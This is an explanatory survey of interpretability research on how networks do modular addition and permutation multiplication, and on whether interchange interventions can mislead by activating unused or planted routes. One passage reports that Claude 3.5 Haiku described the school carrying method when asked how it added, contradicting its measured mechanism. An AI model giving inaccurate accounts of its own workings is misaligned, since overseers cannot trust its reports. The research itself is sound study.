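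Zaghw and colleagues tried this on artificial data with autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. They trained one reference model and ten others, and kept the four of those ten that reconstructed their inputs accurately. Using labelled examples, they found which block of the reference model held each of two concepts. They then changed a concept there and transferred the change to the other four models. The outputs were close to correct, with an error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 when the models reconstructed an input without any change. However, they had designed the autoencoders to match how they generated the data, and language models are not designed to match a known set of blocks.

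## Have published algorithm claims been refuted or revised?

Researchers have revised several published algorithm claims, and the clearest cases concern arithmetic. When a small network learns a single arithmetic task, we can check its answer to every possible input and examine all its weights. If two groups disagree about the network's algorithm, they can train the same kind of network and look for a measurement on which their accounts differ.

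### Adding by rotation

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 + 6 is 2, because the sum is 14 and we drop the full turn of 12. In general, we add two numbers $a$ and $b$ and keep the remainder after dividing by a number $p$, called the modulus.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with $p = 113$, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first the network memorised these pairs and failed on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to answer nearly all the unseen pairs correctly. Memorising the training pairs could not produce this result, so the network must have learned a general procedure.

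Nanda and colleagues claimed that the network adds numbers by turning them into rotations. It picks a frequency $k$ and places each number on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. If the two numbers are at the angles $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, it then finds the cosine and sine of the combined angle from two trigonometric identities:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
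$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

Finally, it gives every possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° (cosine −0.5, sine −0.87) and 6 is at 180° (cosine −1, sine 0). For 8 + 6, the angle-addition identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which is the angle 60°, or two o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

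With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency leaves little room for error. At $k = 1$, neighbouring numbers are about 3° apart, so the right answer scores less than 0.002 higher than the next number. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2, because numbers that are close together at one frequency are far apart at others.

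Nanda and colleagues found these waves throughout the network. They approximated the map from the last hidden layer to the answer scores very closely with ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The predicted sine or cosine of $w_k(a+b)$ explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the activations along each direction.

They also ran ablations that could have contradicted the claim. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the answer scores made the network perform much worse. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced its loss by 70%. If the network had also relied on something the explanation left out, this second ablation should have increased the loss.

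The preprint *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports a similar mechanism in a very different network, an image generator that learned to add numbers presented as pictures. This network also combines periodic features through trigonometric identities.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether all networks that learn this task use the rotation algorithm, which they named the Clock. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer with $p = 59$. One had ordinary attention, which computes how much information to take from each position. The other had fixed attention that weighted every position equally. Both learned to place the numbers on circles and solved the task.

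The Clock has to multiply a value that depends on $a$ by a value that depends on $b$, and ordinary attention makes this possible. The network with fixed attention has no such mechanism. Zhong and colleagues found that it uses another algorithm, the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle and works from the midpoint. Here is what happens on the twelve-hour clock for four sums that all equal 2:

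| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Direction of the midpoint | Distance of the midpoint from the centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 + 1 | 30° and 30° | 30° | 1.00 |
| 8 + 6 | 240° and 180° | 210° | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 330° and 90° | 30° | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 300° and 120° | none | 0 |

The directions 30° and 210° point to opposite ends of the same line through the centre, and doubling either gives 60°, or two o'clock. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only needs to find the line closest to the midpoint. This fails for 10 + 4 because 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. When $p$ is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. A network can use several circles so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one is not nearly opposite on another.

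The two algorithms choose the same answers but give them different scores:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\big(w_k(a-b)/2\big)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on the difference between $a$ and $b$. A Pizza network's score for the right answer should therefore be lower for some differences than for others, while a Clock network's score shouldn't depend on the difference.

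Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called distance irrelevance. They divide the average spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference by its spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference explains almost all the variation in the score, as in a Pizza. The value was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

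A second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares the effect of slightly changing the vector for $a$ with that of slightly changing the vector for $b$. The two effects should be the same in the Pizza, where only the average matters, but the Clock multiplies the vectors, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The similarity was 99.37% with fixed attention and 33.36% with ordinary attention.

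They also removed all but one circle from the network with fixed attention. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. This comparison is stronger evidence than the Pizza formula's good fit alone would have been, since the Clock formula also fits fairly well.

Many of the earlier checks could not have distinguished the two algorithms. A Pizza network also relies on a few frequencies, so removing the others should do little harm. Copying the part of the state that holds the sum from one run into another would probably also work in both, since both compute the sum's angle before they choose an answer. The algorithms differ in how they compute the sum, and this is visible in the scores because the Pizza's scores also depend on the difference between $a$ and $b$.

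Nanda and colleagues' claim about their own network held up. Zhong and colleagues confirmed that transformers with ordinary attention can use the Clock, although when they kept only one circle, the network's scores varied with $a + b$, which is not expected under the algorithm. But the broader expectation that all networks trained on modular addition would learn the Clock was wrong.

The narrowed claim also needs conditions on the architecture. Zhong and colleagues gradually mixed fixed attention into ordinary attention and found a sharp transition between the two algorithms. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention before switching to the Clock. Some networks may use both algorithms, on different circles. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left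 the algorithms in those networks for later work.

### One algorithm after all?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025, preprint) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm. That algorithm is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that we can identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. To add modulo 91, one could add modulo 7, add modulo 13, and find the number from 0 to 90 that fits both answers.

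McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to do exactly this whenever the modulus can be factored. They found frequencies that divide the modulus, but often only one per network, alongside others that don't. Neurons at both kinds of frequency behaved similarly. The researchers therefore replaced their exact hypothesis with an approximate one.

If a neuron's activity follows a wave of frequency 11 and the modulus is 66, the wave repeats every 6 numbers, so the neuron has the same value for 0, 6, 12 and 18. These numbers belong to one coset, which here means a set of numbers with the same remainder modulo 6. With a modulus of 67, the values are 1, 0.996, 0.982 and 0.961. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers with such nearly equal values an approximate coset. Each frequency gives a different approximate coset that contains the answer, and a few of them together are enough to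 identify it.

This account makes a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose that it chooses $m$ frequencies at random and weights them equally. McCracken and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every other by more than a fraction $\delta$ of the highest possible score if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1},$$

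where $n$ is the modulus. For a modulus of 113, a probability of 95% and a margin of 10%, six frequencies are enough. A modulus ten times as large requires only two more. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, in Clocks, in Pizzas and in networks without attention.

Networks with one hidden layer that receive each number as a separate input, without a learned embedding, are an exception. The number of frequencies they use is about half the modulus. Adding a layer or a learned embedding reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

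They also replaced neurons with idealised waves. In networks without attention, doing this in every layer kept accuracy perfect. In transformers, simple waves in $a$ and $b$ were enough in the first layer, but many neurons in later layers needed terms that combine $a$ and $b$.

If a neuron's activity is a simple wave, the neuron must mathematically fire on an approximate coset. The empirical support for the unified account therefore comes mainly from finding that the neurons' activity has this form, and from the number of frequencies. Both findings could have turned out differently, but neither is evidence about how a network combines $a$ with $b$, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ.

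McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a graph-search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. On this view, the earlier claims correctly described particular networks, but those networks differ in implementation rather than algorithm. The difference between the Clock and the Pizza still affects which sums a network performs worse on, so predicting its errors requires the more detailed description. Sun and Toneva suggest that their test for whether two networks share an algorithm could also measure their degree of broad similarity, which may be more useful here than a yes-or-no answer.

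### Multiplying permutations

A permutation rearranges a set of objects, and we multiply two permutations by carrying out one after the other. A group is a set with a rule for combining its members, in which every member has an inverse that undoes it. The permutations of five objects form a group called $S_5$, which has 120 members. Numbers under modular addition also form a group, but the order in which we add them doesn't matter, whereas the order in which we multiply permutations usually does.

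The network receives two permutations $x$ and $y$ and must output their product $xy$, which means applying $y$ first and then $x$. The preprint *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses a setup from earlier work, in which the network trains on 40% of the 14,400 pairs and is tested on the other 8,640. Every permutation in the test pairs also appears in training, so the test measures whether the network can multiply them in pairs it hasn't seen.

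Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the rotation algorithm to groups in general. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(x)$ to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the members:

$$\rho(x)\rho(y) = \rho(xy).$$

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network turns $x$ and $y$ into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with every possible answer $z$ by computing the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(xyz^{-1})$.

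The trace works because it is largest when $z$ is correct. If we represent each permutation of five objects by a 5 × 5 table of zeros and ones that shows where each object goes, the trace counts the objects that stay in place. When $z = xy$, $xyz^{-1}$ leaves all five in place, so the trace is 5. For any other $z$, $xyz^{-1}$ moves at least two objects, so the trace is at most 3.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and kind of network but argued for a different algorithm. In $S_5$, the permutations that send object 1 to place 2 form a coset with 24 members. According to Stander and colleagues, each neuron checks whether the answer belongs to such a coset, and the network combines many such checks.

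The output of a simplified version of such a neuron depends only on the place $j$ to which $y$ sends object 1 and the place $i$ whose contents $x$ moves to place 2. The product $xy$ sends object 1 to place 2 exactly when $i = j$. In this version, $x$ contributes $i$ to the neuron's input and $y$ contributes $-j$. If $i = j$, the total is 0 and the neuron does not fire. If $i = 4$ and $j = 1$, the total is 3, so the neuron fires and raises the scores of all permutations that do not send object 1 to place 2. A partner neuron with the signs reversed covers the cases where $i$ is smaller than $j$.

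### The same neurons under both descriptions

McCracken and colleagues take Stander and colleagues' result as a refutation of Chughtai and colleagues' claim that networks solve all group tasks by multiplying representations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the two accounts overlap. In all the networks they examined, the neurons had both the property Chughtai and colleagues described and the one Stander and colleagues described.

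The simplified neuron fits both descriptions. Its input from $y$ is the same for every permutation that sends object 1 to the same place, so it depends only on a coset. We can also calculate that input as a weighted sum of entries in the table of zeros and ones for $y$, so it comes from a representation.

Wu and colleagues concluded that each earlier account described individual neurons correctly but did not fully explain how they work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the network multiplies the matrices. The account by Stander and colleagues was consistent with many possible weights, including some that would not solve the task.

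The unified account fills these gaps. The network uses a small set $\mathcal{B}$ of vectors that the matrices only rearrange among themselves. For the main representation of $S_5$, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. One part of the network then computes

$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b, b' \in \mathcal{B}} b^{\top}\rho(z)\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a - a^{\top}\rho(y)\,b'\big],$$

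where $a$ is a fixed vector and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Each pair of vectors requires at least one neuron, so the smallest such circuit has 25. Because the matrices only rearrange the vectors, the score turns out to depend on $x$, $y$ and $z$ only through $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$. This combination leaves every object in place exactly when $z = xy$. The right answer therefore has the same lead over its rivals for every input.

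This account also explained why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of $S_5$ much more often than another, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the first representation and ten for the second, so their circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons, respectively.

### An intervention test that could not tell

Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with interventions on their networks. Wu and colleagues repeated these on networks trained to add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from the trivial ones, and therefore no useful exact cosets. The results went in the same direction anyway:

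| Intervention | Accuracy on $S_5$ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the left embedding only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also reduced the loss in both cases. The unified account can explain this even if cosets are not the whole explanation. $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ equals $(t + |t|)/2$, and the $t/2$ terms cancel across all the neurons, so switching to the absolute value roughly doubles the scores.

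These interventions would have counted against the coset account if they had given the opposite results. But a network that can't use exact cosets passes them too, so passing is only weak evidence for the account. McCracken and colleagues' approximate cosets do exist modulo 53, so this comparison doesn't count against their looser claim.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that would reward an explanation for being complete. They used the explanation to prove that the network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. The proof has four steps:

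1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, find the lead $M$ that the right answer is guaranteed to have over every other answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate a limit $L$ on how much of this lead the differences between the idealised network and the real one could remove.
4. Count the inputs for which $M$ is greater than $L$. The real network must answer these correctly.

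Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points in the idealised network. If the differences between the idealised and real networks can reduce that lead by at most 7 points, the real network must also be right. If they could reduce it by 15, the proof doesn't show whether the real network answers this input correctly.

A poor explanation can't produce a high guarantee by accident. If it describes the weights wrongly, the idealised network differs greatly from the real one and $L$ is large. If it leaves some weights undetermined, the proof has to allow for unfavourable values and $M$ is small. Both lower the guaranteed accuracy, and the gap between guaranteed and true accuracy shows how inaccurate or incomplete the explanation is.

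Running the network on all 14,400 inputs gives its true accuracy without any explanation, so an explanation should also make the proof shorter. Under the unified account, the idealised network's lead is the same for every input, so one run is enough to find it. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$ and obtained these averages:

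| Basis of the guarantee | Mean guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Running every input | 100% |
| Coset account | 0% |
| Unified account, all 100 networks | 50.4% |
| Unified account, the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% |

The average of 50.4% combines two different groups. For 45 networks the unified account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, while for about half it guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues then inspected the weights and found 45 networks that did not fit their account. In some, the vector $a$ varied between neurons, and in others some of the pairs of vectors were missing. All of these networks had met the earlier standards, since their neurons fitted both earlier descriptions.

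The 0% for the coset account is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues say that a low guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, because whoever turns the explanation into a proof may do so inefficiently. The coset account also leaves out the network's bias, a fixed amount added to each answer's score, but they still got no useful guarantee when they trained networks without one. This suggests that the account omits something important, although it doesn't rule out that the neurons use cosets.

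Wu and colleagues therefore combined the two rival claims, then limited the combined claim to roughly half of the networks they had trained. McCracken and colleagues have since proposed that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate cosets. They had evidence for modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues for permutations. They left testing on the many other groups to future work.

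### How do language models add?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that the language models they studied do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm. They found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number in a certain range or a result with a certain last digit, and raise the scores of matching answers. For 36 + 59, one neuron might favour answers between 90 and 100 and another might favour answers ending in 5, and it takes both to single out 95.

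Kantamneni and Tegmark reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They found that three language models represent numbers as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of several periods, including 10 and 100. They proposed that the models add with a version of the Clock, combining the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a + b$. Their interventions supported the helix, but they could not isolate the step that combines the helices for $a$ and $b$.

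These accounts can both be true of the same neuron. Suppose that a neuron receives the wave

$$\cos\!\big(2\pi(s-5)/10\big),$$

where $s$ is the sum, and fires only when this exceeds 0.9. The wave equals 1 when $s$ ends in 5 and 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, so the neuron fires only for sums that end in 5. One researcher could describe it as a heuristic for the last digit and another as part of a trigonometric algorithm. The first is describing when the neuron fires, and the second is describing the signal it receives.

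In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers reported a similar division of labour in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the approximate size of the answer and another worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1, so the findings contradicted the model's own claim about its algorithm.

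Nobody has had to abandon either the heuristics or the trigonometry. The two accounts still differ on whether the neurons form a system that works for every number in its range. Separate heuristics could leave gaps. If no neuron covers results between 60 and 70 that end in 7, for instance, errors would cluster there. A complete Clock should have no such gaps, so the two accounts predict different patterns of errors.

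## Can an intervention switch on a route that the network does not use?

Many of the claims so far rest on interchange interventions after which the network's output matched the output expected from an algorithm. A match supports such a claim only if the copied values act through the route that the network uses in ordinary runs. They might instead act through a route that the intervention opens.

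### Three hidden units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden units and outputs $y$:

$$h_1 = x, \quad h_2 = 0, \quad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The network's output always equals its input. Unit $h_1$ varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is causally disconnected. Unit $h_2$ could change the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only unit $h_3$ carries the input to the output.

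Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. The states are then (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We now copy along the direction halfway between the disconnected unit and the dormant one, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$:

1. The base state's coordinate along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, and the source state's is $5/\sqrt{2}$.
2. The copy adds the difference, $4/\sqrt{2}$, times $v$, which is (2, 2, 0).
3. The patched state is (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1).
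4. The output is 0 · 3 + 2 · 2 + 1 = 5.

This is the source's output, just as if we had copied $h_3$. It works for any pair of inputs, because copying from $x'$ into $x$ gives the state

$$\left(\tfrac{x+x'}{2},\; \tfrac{x'-x}{2},\; x\right),$$

whose output is $x'$. Here is what other copies do:

| Copied from the source | Patched state | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
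| $h_1$ and $h_2$, each in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between them | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

A copy along a direction uses that direction twice, first to measure how the two states differ and then to change the base state. Here the measured difference comes entirely from $h_1$, and the effect on the output comes entirely from $h_2$. The copy also sets $h_2$ to 2, a value no input produces.

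### Two checks for a layer in a transformer

Each MLP layer in a transformer computes a vector of hidden activations, multiplies it by a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, and adds the result to the residual stream, the running state that later layers take as input. In GPT-2 small, this matrix turns 3,072 hidden activations into 768 numbers. The space of hidden activations therefore has at least 2,304 independent directions that have no effect on the layer's output. These directions span the null space of the matrix, and the directions orthogonal to them form its row space.

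Makelov and colleagues split a direction $v$ into its parts in these two spaces,

$$v = v_{\text{null}} + v_{\text{row}},$$

and run two checks. One is to patch along $v_{\text{row}}$ alone. If the effect mostly disappears, the original patch relied on differences in the null space, which can't affect the output by themselves. If the effect remains, this is evidence against an illusion. The other check is to compare how much ordinary activations vary along each part. If they vary a lot along $v_{\text{null}}$ and very little along $v_{\text{row}}$, the row-space part is approximately dormant.

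Makelov and colleagues applied these checks to the sentence task with Mary and John. According to the published circuit, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same sentence starting "Then, John and Mary". The right answer to both is "Mary". But if the model receives the position signal from the other sentence, it should treat Mary as the repeated name and answer "John". Copying the other sentence's answer can't produce this result.

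They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction in the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The researchers who described the circuit had found no significant contribution from this MLP layer. The main measure was the percentage decrease in the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the odds of "Mary" over "John". A decrease of more than 100% means the model now tends to give "John" the higher probability, and a negative decrease means the odds of "Mary" have risen.

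| What they patched | Decrease in logit difference | Answers flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

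The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its null-space part is removed, although that part has no effect on its own. In ordinary activations, the two name orders also differ much more clearly along the null-space part than along the row-space part. Both checks point to an illusion, as does the surprising fact that one direction has a larger effect than the whole layer.

The direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all its effect. Every direction there can be read by at least one later layer, so for this comparison Makelov and colleagues defined the row space by what three of the name-copying heads read. They concluded that the residual-stream direction does represent the position of the names.

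### Why such directions should be common

Suppose two parts of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, with an MLP layer between them. The layer receives the signal with the rest of the stream, so its hidden units vary with the signal, including along a direction in the null space of $W_{\text{out}}$, where changes don't affect the layer's output. Changing the hidden units along some other direction would change the signal, because $W_{\text{out}}$ can write to any part of the stream. A patch that combines the two directions seems to show that the layer carries the signal.

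This argument doesn't require the layer to have learned anything about the task. Consistent with this, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP weights with random matrices and found a direction with a stronger effect than the original one.

The same pattern appeared when GPT-2 XL, a larger model, recalled facts. Patching one direction in an MLP layer could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when the patch was limited to the row-space part of that direction, and patching the whole layer had almost no effect.

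This also helps explain a puzzle about ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP layer's weights. Earlier research had found that these edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in a range of middle layers, a ROME edit is approximately the same as an intervention on one direction, and that this intervention does almost nothing without its null-space part. ROME is meant to change the model, so opening a new route isn't a flaw, but a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

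### Is it an illusion or an ordinary representation?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Networks often represent a variable as a pattern over many units, and this pattern need not avoid the null space of the next matrix. A direction that lies partly in the null space might therefore still represent the variable. They agree that such directions will be common, but consider this a fact about the geometry of representations.

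They also point out that a computation such as $x - x + x$ copies its input in two different ways. We can rewrite the three-unit network in this form:

$$y = (h_1 + h_2) - (h_1 - h_2) + h_3 = x - x + x.$$

Patching along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes only the first term, so the output becomes $x' - x + x = x'$. On this reading, the direction holds a copy of the input, and another direction normally cancels its effect.

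Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on the choice of coordinates in this network, and that the MLP layer in GPT-2 small might contain two directions that cancel each other out. They think such a cancellation is unlikely because the same would have to be true of almost every MLP layer between two communicating parts, and because illusory directions appear even when the layer's weights are random.

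Wu and colleagues also argue that the row-space check rejects $h_3$, the unit the network uses to produce its output. The row-space part of $h_3$ is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from input 5 into input 1 with this vector raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

However, this result depends on the vector's length. The formula for patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and this one has length 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, the output is 5 and $h_3$ passes. (Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but this calculation shows that it weakens it.) The illusory direction also passes, because in a network with a single output all row-space parts lie along the same line. The check therefore can't distinguish the two directions here.

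The check works here if we treat $h_1$ and $h_2$ as one component and $h_3$ as a connection that goes around it, as the residual stream does around an MLP layer. Within that component, the row-space part of the illusory direction is $h_2$, and copying $h_2$ has no effect. The check therefore assumes that the boundaries between components are meaningful. Makelov and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that attention heads and MLP layers often do different kinds of work.

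### What survives the reply

The two groups also disagree about the evidence from language models. Wu and colleagues trust an explanation when it has high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the answers, which they take as a failure to find any relevant structure. Their own searches gave an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer.

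They also warn that a large percentage decrease in the logit difference can be trivial. If a model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.505 and an intervention reduces it to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%. The average logit difference in GPT-2 small is much larger, at 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. For a sentence with that logit difference, a decrease of 46.7% would leave odds of about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components contribute to the signal, so one can matter without changing the answer by itself.

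The experiment on facts is weaker because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only make the model return the answer to the source fact used in training. The name experiment avoids this problem because it tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

The reply refutes the claim that a large null-space part proves an illusion. The MLP direction also doesn't show that researchers who insist on high IIA will accept false explanations, since they would have rejected it. But the reply does not refute the central claim. A patch can change a model's preference between answers by moving its state along a direction that barely varies in ordinary runs, so the change in preference doesn't show that the patched layer normally supplies the signal.

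### States that no input produces

The patched state (3, 2, 1) is impossible in an ordinary run of the three-unit network, where the second number is always 0. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions often produce states outside a network's natural range, which they call divergent representations.

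For example, suppose that a network's ordinary states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Some pair of states will give a point outside the shape in the same way for almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in language models. They tested three interventions: DAS, adding the average difference between two classes of states, and replacing states with reconstructions from sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a state from a learned dictionary of features. All three produced states that differed from natural states more than natural states differed from one another.

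A difference between the activations an intervention produces and those that occur naturally can be harmless. If the next computation does not depend on the difference, the output is the same as it would have been without it. The difference can also be harmless when a variable affects the output only through its sign. Changing that variable from 3 to 1 may create a combination with other variables that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because both values are positive.

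The difference is harmful, or "pernicious", if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is silent in ordinary runs and affects the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues construct a network that puts a state in class A if the sum of these three units is positive:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\ u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5),\\ u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4). \end{aligned}$$

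Each class has two possible states. Subtracting the average B state from the average A state gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to each B state should turn it into an A:

| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
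| First B, changed to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, changed to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both changed states count as A. But the first does so through $u_3$, which is inactive for all four natural states, so its success is not evidence of how the network normally recognises an A.

Grant and colleagues confirm this by moving the changed state to the nearest point between the two natural A states, which reduces the sum to 0 and removes the effect. But this correction can't serve as a test, because it also moves the other changed state to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and so removes an effect that came from an ordinary unit. A point between two natural states also may not be natural itself.

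A hidden pathway can also have effects that the experimenter doesn't see. In an extended version of the network, the active $u_3$ also adds to the score for a third class, C. The intervention gives the expected answer in one context but changes the answer to C in another, where a signal of 0.9 in favour of C would be too weak to matter in an ordinary run. Finding all such effects would require testing every context.

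Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A success through $u_3$ supports the claim that adding a certain vector makes the network answer "A", because that claim allows any route to the answer. The same success is misleading as evidence of how the network answers "A" by itself.

Grant and colleagues partly address this by adding a penalty to DAS. For each intervention, they average natural states whose variables have the values that the altered state should have, and penalise the altered state's distance from this average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence between altered and natural states without lowering IIA. But an altered state that is closer to natural ones may still activate a hidden pathway.

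### When researchers plant a hidden route

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which successful interventions used the wrong route. In the preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden routes in four models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The planted units do nothing on the benchmark prompts, so the models' answers stay the same. They become active only when an intervention pushes a later state past a threshold. Switching the units off shows which successful interventions depended on them.

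When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that contained these planted routes, DAS often used them. For the three types of route that push individual units outside their usual range, 81–100% of DAS's successes on a task where the model chooses "he" or "she" came mostly through the planted routes. In GPT-2 small, these searches succeeded 87–91% of the time. High IIA can therefore come mainly from a route that the model never uses on ordinary prompts, which weakens Wu and colleagues' defence.

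How much DAS relies on the planted routes seems to depend on the strength of the model's own signal. When the task was to choose a singular or plural verb, the planted routes accounted for at most 7% of DAS's successes in GPT-2 small, compared with 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model. These figures don't show how often hidden routes arise naturally, because Liu and Chen planted the routes and made them strong enough to affect the answer.

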